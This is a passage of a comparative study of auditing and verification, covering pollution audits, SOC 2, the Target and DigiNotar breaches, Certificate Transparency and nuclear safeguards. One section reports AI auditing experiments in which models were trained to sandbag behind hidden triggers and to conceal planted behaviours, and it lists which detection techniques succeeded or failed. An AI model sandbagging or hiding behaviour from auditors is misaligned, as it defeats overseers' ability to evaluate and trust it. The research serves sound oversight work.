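The eight-point difference is modest, but it came from very little pressure. The client was imaginary, so the auditors never had to face it or justify their decisions to it. They also had reason to be strict, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The bias could well be larger with a real client and future fees at stake, though this experiment can't show by how much.

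A second experiment tested whether people can correct for the bias when they have a reason to. Members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers gave their clients a public valuation, then gave the experimenters a private one, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an impartial expert panel's figure. The private valuations still favored the client, which suggests that the advisers believed their public valuations.

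This makes the Gujarat result harder to extend to audits that rely on judgement. An auditor who knowingly invents readings can stop when paid to be accurate, but one who sincerely believes a biased opinion may not know what to change. The comparison is uncertain because a $3 bonus is a weak incentive and these advisers were not professional auditors. Drawing auditors by lot and paying them from a central fund may still help, because it removes the client relationship that produces the bias.

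Code-of-conduct audits of factories that supply international brands show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when someone on the audit team had visited that supplier before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

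This is weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned the auditors or the source of payment. Suppliers that volunteer to pay for an audit may have less to hide. A returning team may find fewer violations because the supplier fixed those the team reported last time. No second team re-measured conditions in these factories, so a low count could mean either a lenient auditor or a good factory. The result for inexperienced teams illustrates that auditors can also miss violations through lack of skill, however they are paid.

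### Looking for secrets planted in AI models

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains an AI model to misbehave in some hidden way, and another group tries to find out how. Because the organisers already know the answer, the game can test the auditors' skill and access.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran an auditing game with partners on sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adapted an earlier game by Marks and colleagues by adding innocent models, so that the auditors could not win by suspecting every model. A red team of three or four people prepared three innocent models and two sandbaggers, which did worse on some tests unless a hidden trigger was present. The red team also gave several models odd habits, such as overusing double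 negatives, to make the innocent ones look suspicious.

The auditors, a blue team of about the same size, had white-box access to all five models. In the first round they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They rated each model that was not sandbagging more than 90% likely to be a sandbagger, and recommended deploying only one model, which was a sandbagger.

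In the second round, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could also retrain the models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had recommended and correctly cleared one model. But they became less confident that the other sandbagger was sandbagging, which had been their only correct answer in the first round. They finished with two of five models right, below the average of two and a half they would get by tossing a coin for each.

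In the first round, the auditors' probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to double negatives in innocent models, so the team gave them little weight. Short of time, the team never retrained one of the innocent models or used retraining on the test where the second sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis, done after everyone knew the answers, suggested that these steps would have corrected both mistakes. The game had only five models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

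In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed far more trials. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

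| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied fragments of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
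| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques were all black-box. They were no better than chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, so the improvement came from having a second model write a wide range of prompts. On average, white-box tools helped with some of the easier models, where success rose from 40% to 47%, but not with the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

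These results don't show that a customer's view of a model is enough for an audit. Ordinary chat succeeded in only about a third of runs. The better techniques need control over the exact text the model receives, outside the usual conversation format, which a chat window doesn't offer. White-box tools may also look weak here because the agent used them badly. A skilled human team might get more from them, although results from the sandbagging game are not encouraging.

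Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the secret. The best technique found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of runs when they had trained the models on documents describing it. But the advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared when they used example conversations showing the behaviour, followed by the stronger kind of training against confession. An auditor's 80% success rate on test models is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a real model, whose secrets, if it has any, arose in an unknown way. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), none of the black-box techniques found a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model served.

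### From planted models to companies

Auditing a company is harder in some ways than auditing a model planted for an experiment. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had the weights of the models they were judging and could change any input. Godinot and colleagues note that a company's outside auditors often have only black-box access. If a team with the weights and 240 person-hours did no better than chance, an auditor with only a customer account should not expect to catch a similar deception.

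The rules also barred the auditors from learning how the red team had trained the models, trying to identify the original models behind them, or comparing the suspect models with one another. A real audit need not have these limits. An auditor inside a company could ask for training records, interview engineers and test successive checkpoints. These sources might reveal something hidden in the finished model, but the company controls most of them, and neither experiment tested whether they help.

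Most developers are presumably not trying to plant hidden behaviours, so the red team's success mainly shows what a malicious developer could do. Taylor and colleagues note that models that come to sandbag without their developer intending it may be easier to catch, for instance because their written reasoning reveals it, or harder to catch if they adapt to resist the auditors' methods.

Real auditors also don't know whether there is anything to find. In AuditBench, every model had a secret, and the agent wasn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A real auditor that made nine false accusations out of ten would lose its credibility and probably its access. Auditors did much worse in the sandbagging game, which was closer to real conditions because they had to avoid false alarms and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

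Paying AI auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would require a way to tell when they were right. For a narrow measurement, such as a refusal rate, a second team could repeat the test on the same checkpoint. For hidden behaviour, a regulator could mix models with planted behaviours in with the real ones and grade auditors on what they found. This would be a useful check on skill and honesty, provided the auditors couldn't recognise the planted models, but a good grade would be little evidence that they could find other kinds of hidden behaviour.

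Assigning auditors by lot would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and each could do its job in a few day-long visits. An AI auditor may need weeks to learn a company's systems, and there may be few qualified candidates. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. There is some reason for caution, because returning teams in the supply-chain study reported fewer violations, though that may only mean that suppliers had improved.

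Even an accurate report may change nothing if a bad result has no consequences. Gujarat's new rules made auditors report both small and large violations more honestly, but the factories that cut pollution were mostly those with readings high enough to get them shut down.

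## Security audits and what certificates have missed

Companies that store or process other firms' data mostly submit to audits because their customers insist, whereas Gujarat's factories did so because a court ordered it. A business that moves its payroll to a cloud provider can't inspect the provider's computers, so it asks for a report from an auditor who has examined them. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which accountants write to the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

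### What a SOC 2 report rests on

The examination starts from two documents that the provider's management writes. One describes the system and its controls, which are the rules and mechanisms meant to prevent failures, such as a rule that a departing employee's account be closed within a day. In the other, management asserts that the description is fair and that the controls are good enough to meet the provider's commitments to its customers. The auditor tests these assertions and gives an opinion on them. The report contains both documents, the opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results, as in the AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023).

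A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six months or a year, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked, according to *SOC 2*, a white paper from the accounting firm KPMG.

The auditor usually checks a sample to find out whether a control worked. For departing employees, it might ask for a list of everyone who left during the period, pick 25 names and look up when the provider closed each account. If the provider closes 10% of accounts late, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including a late closure, but if it closes 1% late, the chance is only 22%. The provider normally supplies both the list and the account records. A careful auditor compares the list with the payroll, but both may omit contractors.

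Management also chooses much of the scope. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 examination generally covers a particular system, not the whole company. It can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. If a supplier runs part of the service, such as the data centre, management may use the carve-out method, which excludes the supplier's controls. In the AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that outsiders operate. Anyone may use that report, whereas a SOC 2 report is only for readers who know the system well enough to judge what the controls cover.

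A clean Type 2 report is fair evidence that the provider had the controls it listed and mostly followed them. It is weaker evidence that those controls would stop an attacker, because the auditor didn't test them with an attack. The report also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings on AI companies to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind the findings stop holding, which they think could happen within days or weeks.

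### Target's certificate and its penetration tests

In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission and record how far they get. They produce their own evidence, so if a guessed password opens a server, they have shown a weakness without relying on any list from the company. An unsuccessful attack shows much less, because the testers may have lacked the time, skill or permission to try the part that was weak.

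The American retailer Target was certified under the payment card industry's data security standard in September 2013, which meant that it had met about 300 requirements. Its chief financial officer gave the company's account of the breach that followed in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (Mulligan, 2014). Intruders appear to have entered Target's network on 12 November. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers. Target learned of suspicious activity on 12 December, when the Justice Department called. It commissioned penetration tests after the breach.

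The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press coverage and outside analyses. The intruders reportedly stole a login from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing. They moved from there to the cash registers and installed software that copied card data. The card standard required a second login step for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of the register system. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for the second step.

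Target's security software reportedly raised urgent alerts as the intruders installed the programs they used to send the data out, but the security team did not act on them. Mulligan conceded that staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. An auditor checking whether Target had intrusion detection would have found it installed and working, and could have missed that the staff would disregard its alerts.

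Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon's security consultants to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, obtained the confidential results, which Target would neither confirm nor deny. Starting inside the network, the testers found no controls limiting their access to any system. They reached checkout registers in one store through a deli scale in another. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86%. Target already had a thorough programme of scanning for vulnerabilities, but it fixed the problems it found slowly or not at all.

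Verizon also ran an external test from 3 to 14 February 2014, starting from the internet. The testers found some vulnerabilities but could not get into any of the systems they tried. Target had been improving its defences by then, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Even so, the external result alone would have made the network look secure, when it had been largely unprotected against anyone already inside. The real intruders had got inside with a login stolen from a contractor.

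It isn't clear whether Target met the card standard in September and then fell out of compliance, or had never met it. Weak passwords on that scale probably took longer than three months to accumulate, which suggests that the assessor missed them or never examined those systems. The trade publication Digital Transactions noted that Mulligan gave no details of the assessment when he testified to another Senate committee. The publication placed Target on a growing list of retailers and payment processors that had passed their annual inspection less than a year before reporting a breach. The list proves that certified companies can be breached, but it doesn't show whether certification reduces the risk, because card companies require merchants to comply and most large breached merchants will therefore have a certificate either way.

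### The allegations about Delve

Delve is a start-up that automates the collection of evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused it in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) of faking that evidence, generating auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped the reports, and telling clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026), which describes DeepDelver as a former customer, lists further claims, including that Delve invented records of board meetings and tests, and that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature.

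Delve called the accusations misleading and said they contained many inaccuracies. It said that it does not issue reports, that clients choose the independent auditors who do, and that it gives clients templates for documenting their procedures. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, treats the dispute as unresolved.

Auditors reuse standard text and Delve supplies templates, so similar wording would not prove fraud. Identical test results at hundreds of different businesses would be much harder to explain. Mondaq suggests that readers should at least be curious about "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. But each report could look ordinary, and a customer usually sees only its own suppliers' reports, so it would have little chance of noticing the alleged pattern across many of them.

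IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the liability. If the allegations are true, Delve's clients would have paid for tests that nobody carried out. That is a simpler failure than Target's, where the assessor may have tested the wrong things or tested them badly.

### DigiNotar's missing certificates

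Websites prove their identity to browsers with a different kind of certificate, a signed statement that links a site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. Any authority on the list can sign for any site, so someone who takes over one small authority can impersonate Google or a bank.

PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* confirmed, based on an audit, that the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards. A participant in a Mozilla discussion asked whether DigiNotar had a current audit when it was hacked. In reply, Wilson (2011), who kept Mozilla's spreadsheet of trusted authorities, pointed to its certificate under those standards. The thread's title was a question about whether Mozilla would keep accepting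 PricewaterhouseCoopers' reports.

According to *Black Tulip*, the Dutch security firm Fox-IT's report on the attack (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test was broken until 19 July. It then exposed the mismatch, and staff revoked the fraudulent certificates they could find. By the end of July, they believed the incident was over. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faults DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or the authorities.

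On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from his Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites and had rejected one that DigiNotar had signed. For weeks, someone had been using that certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reported a week later that the certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's own records. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 fraudulent certificates but called the list non-exhaustive. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries was no evidence that nothing had happened. This was a failure of completeness, although DigiNotar had not set out to hide these certificates,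 because after the tampering even an honest DigiNotar could no longer produce a full list.

DigiNotar's method of revoking certificates had the same gap. Browsers could check a certificate's status with DigiNotar's server, which normally returned "good" for any serial number not on its list of revoked certificates, so an unrecorded certificate passed. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every serial number it did not recognise.

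DigiNotar's security failures were basic. It kept its certificate servers in a physically secure room, but anyone with one weak password could reach all of them over the network. Fox-IT found no antivirus protection on the servers it examined and outdated software on the public web servers. DShield's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* reports that the Dutch telecommunications regulator found DigiNotar in breach of quite a few points of one of the two standards listed on its audit certificate. DigiNotar had also paid another firm for regular penetration tests. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers had done so by about the same time. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

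### Certificate Transparency

In 2013, Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published a remedy called Certificate Transparency. It requires a certificate authority to put its certificates in public logs if it wants browsers to accept them. The engineers did not try to make audits of the authorities stricter.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates from public authorities if the promises are missing.

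A log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The evidence comes from a Merkle tree, a structure built with a hash function that turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a log of eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, giving H(1) to H(8). It joins H(1) and H(2) and hashes the pair to get H(1–2), then does the same with the other pairs. It combines H(1–2) and H(3–4) in the same way to get H(1–4), and continues until a single hash remains, H(1–8), called the root. Changing one letter in any certificate changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both.

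An inclusion proof lets someone check that a certificate is in the log without downloading the rest. For the third certificate in a log of eight, the operator supplies H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). The person checking hashes the certificate to get H(3), combines it with H(4) to get H(3–4), combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), and combines that with H(5–8). If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The proof for eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A billion is about 2^30, so a log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

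A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Say the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root came from H(1–4) and H(5–6). The operator supplies those two hashes and H(7–8). The checker confirms that the first two produce yesterday's root and that all three produce today's. If the operator had altered or dropped any of the first six certificates, no three hashes would produce both roots. For a billion entries, this proof also takes about 30 hashes.

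Neither proof can show whether a certificate is fraudulent. To detect fraud, programs called monitors download every new entry and look for particular names. Anyone can run a monitor, and a site owner can subscribe to a service that sends an alert whenever a certificate for the site's name appears.

An operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of its log and showing one to browsers and the other to monitors. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. To catch this, people in different places have to compare the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator lied. Browsers also generally accept an operator's promise to log a certificate without asking for the inclusion proof. They require promises from at least two logs, so a single dishonest operator can't deceive them alone.

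If these rules had been in place in 2011, browsers would have refused the Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder published it. If it was published, a monitor could have found it within a day or so of 10 July, seven weeks before DigiNotar revoked it. Wiping DigiNotar's records would not have helped the intruder, because the logs would have been elsewhere.

The system works because a fraudulent certificate is useless until someone shows it to a browser, but a developer can hide a failed safety test by never showing it to anyone. Public logs of test results could stop a developer from altering results after publishing them, but an outsider would still need something like a cloud company's billing log to discover an omitted run. The logs also work only for information that can be public. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware are attempts to verify claims about data that has to stay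 private.

### What the logs have exposed

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com during an internal test. Google found it in the logs and announced this on its security blog that month. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates, affecting five organisations. Google then found more in the logs, in what it described as a few minutes' work. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

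Browser makers already required Symantec to pass regular audits. Symantec's own first count of its wrongly issued test certificates, made while Google was watching, missed more than 99% of them. This was plausibly an honest error, since Symantec had little to gain from test certificates. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used public certificate logs to find more than a hundred further certificates that Symantec's authorities had wrongly issued. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's existing certificates the following year.

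A logged certificate may still be wrongly issued, because the logs accept certificates without checking who requested them. The owner of the name has to notice the certificate and get it revoked. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet directory service run by Cloudflare. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, though Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone raised them on a public mailing list. Cloudflare, which runs transparency logs and sells monitoring, admitted that its own alerts had failed.

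## How arms inspectors check declarations that may be incomplete

A state can keep plutonium in a hidden store for years, whereas a fraudulent web certificate is useful only if it appears in public. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna linked to the United Nations. These checks, known as safeguards, start from an inventory that the state itself writes. Until 1991 the agency concentrated on whether these inventories were correct, but since then it has also had to check whether they are complete.

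### The declaration and the checks on it

A state first declares all its nuclear material and describes each facility that handles it, including the layout, the amount and form of the material, and its route through the plant. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the description. They divide the plant into zones called material balance areas, and the operator must record everything that enters or leaves each zone.

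About once a year the operator takes an inventory of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the result with the accounting records. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes items, which are separate units such as fuel rods or drums that inspectors can count, from bulk material, which is loose liquid, gas or powder that has to be measured. Inspectors count the items, pick some at random and measure the radiation they give off to confirm that their contents match the labels. If they need a more precise answer, they send small samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria. Inspectors sometimes accept a detection probability well below certainty. In the glossary's example, a check on fresh reactor fuel has a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect, such as a dummy item.

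Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. As long as both are intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles of uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5%, a particle at 60% needs explaining. Removing every particle is very hard, so the swipes provide independent evidence even inside a building that the state controls.

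The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough uranium enriched to 20% or more to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency estimates in its glossary that a state with everything else ready could turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks. It therefore aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's governing board, says that the agency reminded Iran of this goal in 2025.

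### What a material balance can miss

For each zone, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. In a plant that dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, it rarely is, because every figure is measured and some material sticks in the pipes. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. That leaves 40 kg unaccounted for, or five significant quantities. But if the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the 8 tonnes handled, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the 40 kg gap could easily be measurement error.

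If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of years when the state takes nothing, it has to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. The table gives the chance of an alarm during the year. The last column assumes that the plant draws up a monthly balance, each with an independent 1% error, and that the state takes all the missing material in one month.

| Plutonium removed | Yearly balance | Monthly balances |
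|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 12% |
| 24 kg | 9% | 84% |
| 80 kg | 26% | over 99% |
| 264 kg | 95% | over 99% |

With a yearly material balance, a state that removes enough for one bomb is hardly more likely to set off an alarm than an honest state. Monthly balances make a large, sudden theft considerably easier to detect, but they help much less when the theft is gradual. If the state takes 24 kg at 2 kg a month, the chance of detection falls to about 11%. Real measurement errors are also harder to deal with than those assumed here, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month.

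Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant shows how such gaps can arise without theft. In 2003 Japan reported that, after about 25 years of operation, the plant's books showed 206 kg more plutonium than anyone had measured. It later attributed most of the difference to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. That is still more than seven significant quantities, although nobody has produced evidence of diversion.

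Because of this limit, the agency doesn't rely on accounting alone. At large plants it draws up frequent material balances, keeps inspectors on site and installs its own instruments on tanks and pipes. Inspectors examine the plant during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go, and afterwards watch the exits with cameras and radiation detectors. Safeguards agreements make accounting the fundamental measure and describe containment and surveillance as complementary, but at a plant of this size the agency depends heavily on the complementary measures. Inspectors don't have to explain a discrepancy as fully as the regulators did with Volkswagen, since they have no duty to establish who took missing material or what for.

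### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Checks on declared material can work perfectly and still miss an undeclared plant. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, and the declared material passed their checks. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in Tuwaitha buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks leaving a base near Fallujah with parts of machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Intelligence from other governments had helped the inspectors find the equipment.

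In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, but physical samples taken by inspectors contradicted this. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. If there had been only one campaign, every sample should have given the same date, but the samples indicated separations in three different years. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

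The samples proved the declaration wrong but couldn't show how much plutonium it left out. To find out, the agency wanted to examine two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores in American satellite photographs. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection, a power in its standard agreements that it had almost never used. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994. But North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

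South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, though President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this only in March 1993. The country cooperated with inspectors, who had to work out whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and calculated a balance for uranium-235 alone, because all the uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into the plant must have come out in either the product or the depleted leftovers, called tails.

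This method is sensitive to small differences in the uranium-235 content of the tails. A hypothetical plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium receives 711 kg of uranium-235. If its tails contain 0.50% uranium-235, it can have made about 236 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If they contain 0.45%, it can have made about 291 kg, and the extra 55 kg amounts to two significant quantities. The agency found an apparent discrepancy in South Africa's balance, but after further investigation it judged the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have produced. That conclusion falls short of proof that nothing is missing, and the agency could reach it only because South Africa had kept its records and opened its sites.

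### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the agency's board approved the model Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement for states. It widens the declaration to activities that involve no nuclear material but that a secret programme would need, such as making centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. States must also declare uranium mines, relevant research, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. A state hiding a programme therefore has to keep its declaration consistent with many more facts, some of which other governments also report. If one country declares an export of centrifuge parts and the buyer declares no import, the agency can ask about the discrepancy.

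Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. They must normally give 24 hours' warning, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They may ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access to those places, it must try to satisfy the agency by other means, so the protocol falls well short of a right to search anywhere.

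The IAEA's conclusions about a state depend on this access. For 2024, the agency counted 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them, but for 61 it drew that conclusion only about declared material. States without a protocol cannot get the conclusion that covers all material.

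The IAEA may stop drawing a conclusion about a state without suspecting it of anything. A 2025 EU statement on safeguards noted that the agency could not draw the wider conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material. The agency had found no proliferation concern there. It has also stopped drawing any conclusion for a group of states with little or no nuclear material, whose agreements follow an old standard text that limits verification.

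### Access that protects secrets

States and companies have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors from seeing everything inside a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through managed access. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can watch the exits in the meantime.

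Once the inspectors are inside, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing about a company's other products. It can also offer random selective access, which lets the inspectors choose an agreed number of buildings to enter. If they pick 10 of 50 buildings and the state is hiding something in only one, they have a 20% chance of entering it. The state can't lower that chance by leaving a building off the list, because the inspectors can count the buildings themselves. When the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

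How well a challenge inspection would work is unknown, because no member demanded one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though there were occasions to do so. For example, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and for the next decade the body that implements the convention kept reporting that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete.

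### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Twice a year the two countries exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and launchers. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and each side notified the other when it moved or destroyed one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites such as storage facilities and test ranges.

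When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts had to commit to the whole list before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, and they had to stop moving missiles soon after the inspectors named the site. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, a single inspection would have a 10% chance of finding such a missile, and ten independent inspections would have about a 65% chance. The hosts could cover the warheads, because the treaty required only a count. The treaty did not address the harder problem of proving that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

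Satellites covered much of the remaining risk. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its forces in ways that would impede verification, and silos and submarines are hard to hide from them. But satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

The two countries made more than 300 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, including its data exchanges. The United States then withheld its own data. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

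### Iran since June 2025

Swipe samples had exposed an omission in Iran's declaration long before the agency lost access. In 2003, after delays and extensive renovation, Iran let inspectors take samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric. They found enriched uranium particles that did not fit Iran's account, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. It blamed some of the highly enriched particles on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and later analysis tended to support this. Explaining the particles took much longer than proving that the declaration was incomplete.

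Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. At the same time, it stopped following a rule that requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. The earlier version of the rule let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The IAEA warned in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

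On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate on undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

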